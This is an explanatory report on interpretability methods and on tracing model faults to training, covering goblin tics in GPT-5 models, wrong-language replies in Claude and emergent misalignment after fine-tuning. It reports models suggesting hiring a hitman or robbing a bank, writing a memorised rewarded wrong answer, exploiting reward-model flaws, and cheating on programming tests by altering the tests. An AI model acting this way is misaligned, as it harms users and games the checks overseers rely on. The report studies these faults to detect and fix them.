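Outsiders can't trace Claude, but they can now use the method on open-weight models. The software library *circuit-tracer* builds and displays the graph and lets the user change features, provided that transcoders already exist for the model. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced the tool in June 2025 and a version of circuit tracing that includes attention in April 2026. The later version is meant to fill the gap that made the multiple-choice graph useless. Neuronpedia also published replications and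 extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, who worked on them together. All this makes it much easier to start tracing, but a person still has to interpret the graph.

Arora and colleagues trace circuits through the model's own neurons, so they don't need to train a transcoder. They report that neurons explain a model's calculations as sparsely as SAE features do. Ameisen and colleagues, however, had found that transcoder features clearly outperformed neurons on all their measures. The difference may come from the models or from how each group estimated attribution. The two groups also addressed somewhat different questions, because an explanation that uses few neurons is easy to interpret only if people can tell what those neurons do.

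The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives up on tracing the whole path. It shows which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. It works like the logit lens, but first translates the middle layer's numbers with a table, Jₗ:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

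The derivative measures how a small change at layer l affects the last layer, at the same token or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, so the resulting table shows an activation's usual effect rather than its effect in one text. They multiply a token's activation at layer l by this table, then apply the model's normal last step to get a ranked list of words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" along the way, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On faulty code, it showed that the model had registered the bug. This could help a developer whose coding assistant approves bad code. If words about an error appear in the lens, the model has detected the problem, and the fault lies in what it does next. If they don't appear, the model may still have detected the problem, because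 the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token and gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers.

The model also seems to rely on the words in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the activations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens is much quicker to read than a graph, but it lists words without showing how the model arrived at them. The next case covers natural language autoencoders, which put activations into whole sentences.

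### Whether single neurons are legible after all

Circuit tracing replaces neurons with features because researchers believed that most neurons mix too many meanings to interpret. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this belief, which he had helped to establish, in an essay titled "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". In 2023, while at OpenAI, he interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500.

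His estimate is higher still for Qwen3-32B, a newer open-weight model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that, in his preliminary audit, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is presumably one direction of a neuron's activity, positive or negative.

Cammarata argues by reinterpreting old examples. He thinks one neuron in an image model detects pointed shapes, because it responds to cat faces, car fronts, fox faces and V-shaped flames, and is inhibited by rounded shapes. Researchers had long treated its response to both cats and cars as proof that networks combine concepts arbitrarily. In his view, a neuron starts with one pattern and picks up related ones during training. He describes a language neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it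 yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would think they were unrelated.

*I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes an observer who noticed that much of the excitement about the work came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability, while researchers in the field said it was fine. Dean Ball, one of the enthusiasts at OpenAI, was more cautious in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He warned that Cammarata might be wrong, or right about the finding but wrong about what it means. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

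Nanda's main complaint, as IBTimes UK reports it, is that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. This seems to me the crux.

The result depends on how far apart two patterns can be and still count as one meaning. Chance is not the problem, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. Mowshowitz also points out that the apparent rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent compares different things. The figures come from different models, and Cammarata had much better AI tools the second time. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

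For debugging, a generous definition of what counts as one job for a neuron could cause the same trouble as a bad label. If Monitor's "Bible verses" neurons respond to a pattern of numbers and punctuation, they might well count, on Cammarata's account, as having one main job with a few offshoots. But someone who read only the label would not expect them to affect how the model handles decimals. A stricter test would check whether a neuron's description predicts its activity on new text, including weak activity, and how removing the neuron affects the model's answer.

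In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) offer a check that compares a neuron's weights with the model's vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on choosing example texts. If the neuron encodes one coherent concept, a few words stand out sharply from the rest, a pattern called high kurtosis. Their method uses this pattern to split mixed neurons into separate directions without running the model. It could show whether the weights of neurons that Cammarata counts as clean also point to a single concept.

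Nanda also has an objection that better labels would not remove. He worries, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it, because its role can depend on which other neurons are active. Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature is a harmless example. Its label was accurate, and the researchers had checked it on 10,000 sums, but they had to look at other texts to discover that the feature also helps to date journal articles.

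## Two odd habits traced to training: goblins in GPT-5 models and wrong-language replies in Claude

An attribution graph can show how a trained model reached one answer, but not why training made the model work that way. A developer who wants to keep a bad habit out of the next model needs to know what in the training produced it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an investigation of this kind. OpenAI counted words and compared scores in its training records, and found why its models kept mentioning goblins. To learn why early versions of a Claude model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Anthropic started by turning the model's activations into sentences.

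### How goblins got into ChatGPT

After a chat model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further in two ways, both of which contributed to the goblin habit. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

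OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) starts in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few of them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, which OpenAI did not find especially alarming at the time. The article gives no starting rate, but a 175 per cent rise could be easy to overlook if it meant, for example, going from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers.

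A word can also become more frequent for ordinary reasons, such as more users asking about fantasy games. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the subject, defines a tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the conversation needs. Identifying a tic by that definition requires comparing the word's frequency with its frequency in similar texts.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often. This time, OpenAI found a connection with the personality that users had chosen for ChatGPT. One option, "Nerdy", made up 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response in the other styles. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been spread more evenly if the habit had come from an internet trend.

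This still didn't show that training was the cause. The Nerdy setting instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead any model to mention goblins occasionally. People who choose that setting may also talk more about fantasy. But the word "goblin" had become more common from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was making it more frequent.

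OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Since the answers compared were to the same task, the subject of the conversation can't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it checked, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and the reward was equally likely to score either kind of answer higher, creature answers would come out ahead in at least 16 of 21 datasets about once in 75 tries.

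It's less clear what the reward favoured. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so the score may have depended on the general style rather than the word. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "glitch" in a finished answer and scoring both versions, but it describes no such test. If the reward favoured playfulness, it could produce other tics even after the goblins had gone.

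Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt. To find out why, OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned them during training, with and without that prompt, and found that both rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, the rate without it might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. Only the Nerdy answers received the reward, so OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from them to the other answers.

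That is the most natural reading, but something else in the training could have raised both rates. A cleaner test would train two copies of a model, only one with the Nerdy reward, and then count how often each mentions goblins without the prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes data for a smaller experiment on how such habits generalise. The open-weight model Qwen3-4B answered 10,000 user messages under an instruction that repeated the opening of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt and required a goblin in every answer. The researchers kept only the answers that included one. Such data can show how a habit spreads when a model imitates examples, but not how a reward starts it.

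### The feedback loop and the fixes

OpenAI's explanation for the growth from model to model is a loop between the two kinds of training:

reward for playful answers → some rewarded answers mention goblins → the model writes about goblins more often → its answers become fine-tuning data → the model writes about goblins more often still

Suppose 2 in 100 Nerdy answers mention a goblin, and those answers score slightly higher than the others. Reinforcement learning might raise the share to 10 in 100. If the developer then uses 1,000 Nerdy answers for supervised fine-tuning, about 100 will mention goblins. If those examples leave out the Nerdy prompt, the model will learn to mention goblins in ordinary conversation, where the reward never applied.

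A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so someone had to check how each word was used before filtering it out. These results support the loop as an explanation, although OpenAI doesn't say how much of the habit came from these examples and how much directly from the reward.

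OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions from GPT-5.4 soon dropped. Retiring the personality could have caused this drop without any change to the model, since the personality accounted for two thirds of the mentions.

OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it knew the cause, and the habit persisted in the new model. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, and employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. OpenAI responded with an instruction, which Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported from the published files for Codex. As quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it forbids talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant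 to the user's query". OpenAI also published a command for users who want to restore the goblin references.

This one sentence was the easy fix for Codex users, and writing it didn't require knowing the cause. But it works only where OpenAI inserts it, and the habit stays in the model. Knowing the cause let OpenAI change how it trained later models. OpenAI's account includes no goblin count for a model trained entirely after those changes, so it doesn't show how well they worked.

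The breakdown by personality in 2026 required only ordinary records of ChatGPT's use. If OpenAI had done the same in November, it might have found the link to Nerdy about four months earlier, possibly before GPT-5.5 began training. As OpenAI describes it, the inquiry did not involve reading the model's activations.

### English messages, Russian replies

The fault in Anthropic's Claude was more serious. According to the *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with Claude Opus 4.6, early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to messages written entirely in English. In one example, someone wrote at 3 a.m. that their mother was asleep in the next room and that they were drinking vodka, couldn't sleep and felt like dying. The model answered in Russian, which would have been useless to someone in distress who couldn't read it.

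The model seems to have connected the message with Russia before it reached the word "vodka", the most obvious trigger. To check when the connection first appeared, Anthropic ran a tool that writes a description of the activations at each token. At "next", well before "vodka", the description included the phrase "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia also became active. At "sitting", also before "vodka", the tool described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

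Anthropic then looked at five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it.

The system card called the tool an "activation oracle" and gave no cause for the fault. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gave the cause and described the tool in full. It calls the tool a "natural language autoencoder" (NLA) and uses "activation oracle" only for models that answer a researcher's specific questions about an activation.

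### Turning activations into sentences

An NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, as an SAE does. The difference, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets out, is that ordinary English takes the place of the SAE's dictionary, so nobody has to label the entries afterwards. The NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

h → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → ĥ

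Here h is an activation from one layer of the model. The verbalizer receives h in the place where a token's list of numbers would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only those paragraphs and calculates ĥ, its estimate of the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

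E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means its reconstruction is perfect. If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

The two copies train together. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its description gets a higher reward the closer ĥ is to h. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The reward doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, and in some early experiments the text turned into gibberish while the FVE rose.

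To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on pairs of these summaries and the matching activations, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original style. The descriptions start out as one model's guesses about another, and the researchers accept that this introduces unknown biases.

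They also checked whether the verbalizer was passing information in a hidden code, for example in its choice of words. If it were, rewording its descriptions would ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their plain meaning.

### What the descriptions get wrong

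The descriptions often include false details. For a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention.

The description at "next" in the vodka message was also literally false, since the text opened in English, but its theme, Russian, was useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in general, claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about details, and even false claims usually had some connection to the text. Claims that came up at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

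Reconstruction helps less with separating true claims from false ones. Deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a related weakness. For each of 40 conversations, another model scored the true account of an activation against eight alternatives. The true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons with fluent versions of the same account in which one, two or four claims had been falsified. Chance would give 50 per cent. This happens because the training reward favours descriptions that distinguish one activation from others, and a description can do that even if some of its facts are wrong.

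Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the inventions worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that the standard method adds more unsupported details as training continues, even as the descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do. Chen studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models rather than Claude, which may explain the difference. Chen also proposes a new training signal that limits the growth of these details.

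Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by extending the method, for example by letting the NLA use activations from several layers and tokens. They also found that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks, so a higher FVE is not a reliable sign of a better debugging tool.

Even a true description may concern information that the model doesn't use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) distinguishes how well a description rebuilds an activation from how sensitive the model is to a change in one of the description's claims, and argues that the two diverge in practice. As with a probe, testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried one on a poem. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the next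 line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. With a strong enough change, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense, but the new rhymes are good evidence that the model was using the information in the description.

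The same experiment could be run on the vodka message by changing "Russian" to "French" in the description and checking whether the reply came out in French. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such test. They did replace "vodka" with "champagne" in the message, and the model still answered in Russian, so it didn't need the word "vodka". In the five conversations, descriptions rarely mentioned any foreign language except the one the model later used. Together with the SAE feature, which comes from a separate method, these checks make it very likely that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker from early in the message. But the model switched languages in all five conversations. To learn whether this information also led to the switch, researchers could compare them with similar messages that received an English reply. If the descriptions for those messages mentioned Russian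 just as often, something else must have decided the language.

### From the descriptions to the training data

The early and persistent references to the user's supposed native language led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some fine-tuning examples had started out in another language, and that somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language and reply in it. The researchers later found examples that fitted this description in the training data.

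Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, says this data caused the fault. The technical paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, which fits the evidence better. Neither gives the number of faulty examples or compares the rate of wrong-language replies before and after removing them. Retraining a copy of the model without those examples would have settled the question. The explanation is still convincing because the researchers predicted an unusual kind of error in the data before they found it.

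The NLA may not have been necessary for finding the cause. A model that answers English prompts in Russian might well have learned to do so from English prompts with Russian answers, and an ordinary language-detection program could have searched the fine-tuning data for such pairs. It would also have flagged legitimate examples, such as translation requests, which someone would have had to sort out. The NLA's descriptions narrowed the search to translated prompts, but nobody has reported how much time that saved.

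The system card describes another fault that Anthropic traced to training, with firmer evidence from the records. On a geometry problem, Claude repeatedly worked out the correct area, 24, but then wrote 48. In training, it had received a higher reward for 48 because the stored answer was wrong. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong stored answers. An attribution graph and the activation descriptions both suggested that the model had memorised 48 and recalled it while still reading the problem. But the decisive check was to solve the problem again and compare the result with the stored answer.

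Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared these approaches more systematically on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku deliberately trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. The model added chocolate to recipes, for example, because invented documents in its training text said that reward models prefer this. AI agents then had to find the common cause of this and dozens of other habits. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, and agents with other tools in less than 3 per cent.

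When agents could search the text that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA did not improve their results. Agents that could also search the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data did worse, because they mostly searched that later data, which did not contain the answer. The NLA improved the results of these agents. It therefore seems most useful when the training data is missing, or when there is too much of it to know where to start.

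### What a customer could have found out

Tracing the goblins required three kinds of record: ChatGPT's responses labelled by personality, the answers from reinforcement learning with their rewards, and a searchable copy of the fine-tuning data. Tracing the wrong-language replies also required the fine-tuning data, along with the model's weights and a trained NLA. For Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, the reinforcement learning stage of an NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes. Describing a 50-token message takes about 25,000 tokens, which is manageable, but a 10,000-token conversation takes 5 million, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical.

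A customer who uses GPT-5.5 or Claude over the internet could count goblins in their own logs, or swap "vodka" for "champagne" in a prompt and see that the reply was still in Russian, but they could not compare the rewards for two answers to the same task or find an English prompt paired with a Russian response in the training data. A customer with an open-weight model could get further. Anthropic has released NLAs for several such models, and these might show that the model represents certain users as Russian speakers. But developers can release a model's weights without its training data, and without that data the customer could only guess at the faulty examples.

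Many customers wouldn't need to know the cause. An instruction to reply in the language of the message might be enough, and they could test it on a few hundred messages in an afternoon. They still wouldn't know whether the model responds differently in other ways to users it classifies as non-native speakers, for instance by simplifying its answers. Only the developer can remove the faulty training examples, and until then customers have to repeat the test with every new version of the model.

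## Fine-tuning for one task that changes behaviour elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic found the goblins and the wrong-language replies in models they had trained themselves. A company that adapts someone else's model can cause similar problems. It typically fine-tunes the model on a few thousand examples of the work it wants done, then tests the new version on that work. Such a test can miss large changes in the model's other behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that the model acted against its developers' intentions, in this case by promoting harm.

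### The insecure-code experiment

The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole and no warning about it. According to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*, a Spanish news report on the version published in Nature, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, while the original hardly ever did. The retrained model also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original. When a user complained about her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

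The 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to how widespread the problem was, but it's still alarming for a model that had only learned to write bad code.

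Betley and colleagues also trained control models. Training on secure code didn't produce misaligned answers, so the cause was not simply fine-tuning on code. A model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for educational purposes also seemed to stay aligned. This suggests that the misalignment came less from the insecure code itself than from what supplying it unasked implied about the assistant.

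### Comparing features before and after

Behavioural tests had found the problem, but they didn't explain why fine-tuning a model on insecure code should lead it to give advice about hitmen. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They work at OpenAI, so they had access to the model's weights.

They first showed that the effect also occurs outside code. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of these fields caused broad misalignment, but training on correct ones did not. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong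 ones, and they are harder to spot.

Wang and colleagues then compared the model's SAE features before and after fine-tuning, a method called model diffing. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* likens it to a "git diff", a list of the lines that changed between two versions of a program's code. Unlike a git diff, which lists every change exactly, an SAE shows only changes that its dictionary can express.

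The comparison started with 44 test prompts. For each of the SAE's 2.1 million features, Wang and colleagues calculated

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and selected 1,000 features whose activation had increased. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they intervened on each one:

h′ = h + αd

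Here h is a token's activation at the layer where the SAE was trained, d is the feature's direction, and α sets how strongly the feature is raised (if positive) or lowered (if negative). They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten, feature 10, is active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to make a chatbot play a character who ignores the rules. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Raising it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and lowering it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. Several of the others relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

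This suggests that fine-tuning strengthens one of the many characters, some of them nasty, that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. Acting like a nasty character makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so fine-tuning reinforces that character, including its other habits. The written reasoning of another OpenAI model, o3-mini, supports this explanation. After reinforcement learning that rewarded insecure code, its chain of thought sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Anyone who could read that reasoning would have had a good hint without an SAE, but only the interventions showed that changing such a feature changes the answers.

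The toxic persona does not explain all of the misbehaviour, however. Raising it led to more illegal suggestions but not to more factual errors, which raising a sarcasm feature did cause. No single feature produced quite the same pattern of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models.

Later work has tested parts of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, which supports the view that fine-tuning strengthens something already present. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that separately trained models can produce similar directions with different components. A repair aimed at one component might therefore fail in another model.

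### Whether the feature gave an earlier warning

Wang and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of 6,000 good and bad examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. At 5 per cent, or 300 bad examples, the toxic persona's activation was already substantially higher, although the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test.

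This looks like an early warning, but it could be a false alarm, since nobody had seen those models misbehave. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the warning may have been genuine. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. They then asked the models to answer the same questions as a Python string, which made the prompts look more like the training data. With only 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, the rate was 22.3 per cent for GPT-4o and 31.2 per cent for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment appeared even with 5 per cent insecure code.

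The toxic persona feature may have risen in the earlier experiment because the models had acquired a fault that the 44 prompts didn't trigger. This is a guess, since the two groups used different mixtures, but it would be easy to check by measuring the feature in models with and without the Python instruction. Dubiński and colleagues exposed the fault by changing the prompt, without looking at internals.

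The feature would have been more useful in another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, where a developer who saw only the misalignment score might have stopped testing. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 answers that cheated on programming tests, for example by altering the tests. The model scored 0 per cent for misalignment, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a control model. Further tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. For instance, it was more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have.

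But the toxic persona feature can also be barely active when answers are bad. This happened in some models trained on human-written data, whose answers were both misaligned and rather incoherent. Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, but a company would still want to know about it. They also report that the feature perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models, though this is less impressive because they had selected the feature partly for its increase in nine of those misaligned models.

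They acknowledge that their audit was easy because they knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that elicited it. To make it harder, they ignored those questions and compared activations only on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations increased most. A person could read 100 feature descriptions in an hour or two, although picking out the dangerous ones without knowing what to look for would be harder.

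### Screening training data with persona vectors

Persona vectors offer a way to look for trouble before fine-tuning starts. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025 in a paper with researchers from Anthropic. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Researchers use it to produce one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, then take the difference:

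v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To screen a training example, they compare its answer with the answer the model would have given to the same prompt:

score = (h_training − h_own) · v / |v|

Here h_training and h_own are the model's average activations on the two answers, and |v| is the vector's length. The score measures how much further the training answer lies in the direction of the trait than the model's own answer. If the trait is malice, and the training answer has a value of 3.0 along v while the model's own answer has 0.5, the score is 2.5. This example is more worth checking than one that scores 0.1. Chen and colleagues report that such scores helped predict how a dataset would change a model's character, and could also be used to flag individual examples.

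The obvious alternative is to check the training data directly. A security scanner would probably have flagged many of the 6,000 insecure programs, and another language model could check health advice for errors. Persona vectors are worth adding only if they find examples these checks miss and don't take too much extra work. They also cover only traits somebody has thought to describe.

Other researchers use a model's internals to decide what to test or which data to remove. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. A developer might use this to choose the riskiest questions to test. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces persona features back to the training data. It compares the misaligned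 model with a copy trained on harmless data from the same field, so that a feature that increases in both, such as one for medical vocabulary, cancels out.

### How easily further training reverses the effect

Wang and colleagues repaired the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it again on secure code, without using its internals. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had dropped to 0.1 per cent. Those steps should total 140 examples, but the paper gives 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 per cent, but the resulting model was more likely to keep writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

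A little more training seems to fix the problem, at least on the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues used much more, 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat, and the models could still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from coding. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control data also gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose. A company that tested only with the usual questions would conclude that its repair had worked and launch a model that still misbehaved in the setting it was trained for.

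Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found another reason to distrust quick repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. This apparent resistance came largely from a difference in length, as the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round misaligned the model again.

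Rao and colleagues also tracked how the direction of the weight changes shifted during training, and found that these shifts didn't consistently match the model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* criticises evidence of this kind as merely correlational, because it lacks an intervention or a matched control. Rao and colleagues' finding doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, who did intervene, but it's a reason not to use an internal measurement as a warning sign just because it's convenient.

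Stopping training earlier may be safer than repairing the model afterwards. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of open-weight models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy that was not significantly more misaligned than a control trained on secure code. On average, that copy had already learned 93 per cent of the task. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o during training, but reducing its learning rate (the size of each training step) to 3 per cent of its previous value removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of the task performance.

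This takes few resources, and customers can reduce the learning rate without access to the weights. But "not significantly more misaligned" can also mean that the test was too small to detect the difference. One early-stopped model, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts, so early stopping may have hidden the fault in that case.

### Replications and newer models

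Whether fine-tuning causes the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models, only two showed it in both training runs and three more showed it in one. The two consistent cases, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each have more than 200 billion weights, so the researchers suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code reliably causes the effect only in very large models.

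Bad advice seems to affect smaller models too. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. Size also had no clear effect in the broadest comparison so far, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. They scored each kind of misbehaviour as

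Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the rate of misbehaviour. If deception rises from 60 to 80 per cent, Δ is 0.5, because half of the possible increase has happened. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though that model also lost general ability, which may account for part of its score. The newest models changed least, with 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The controls scored close to zero.

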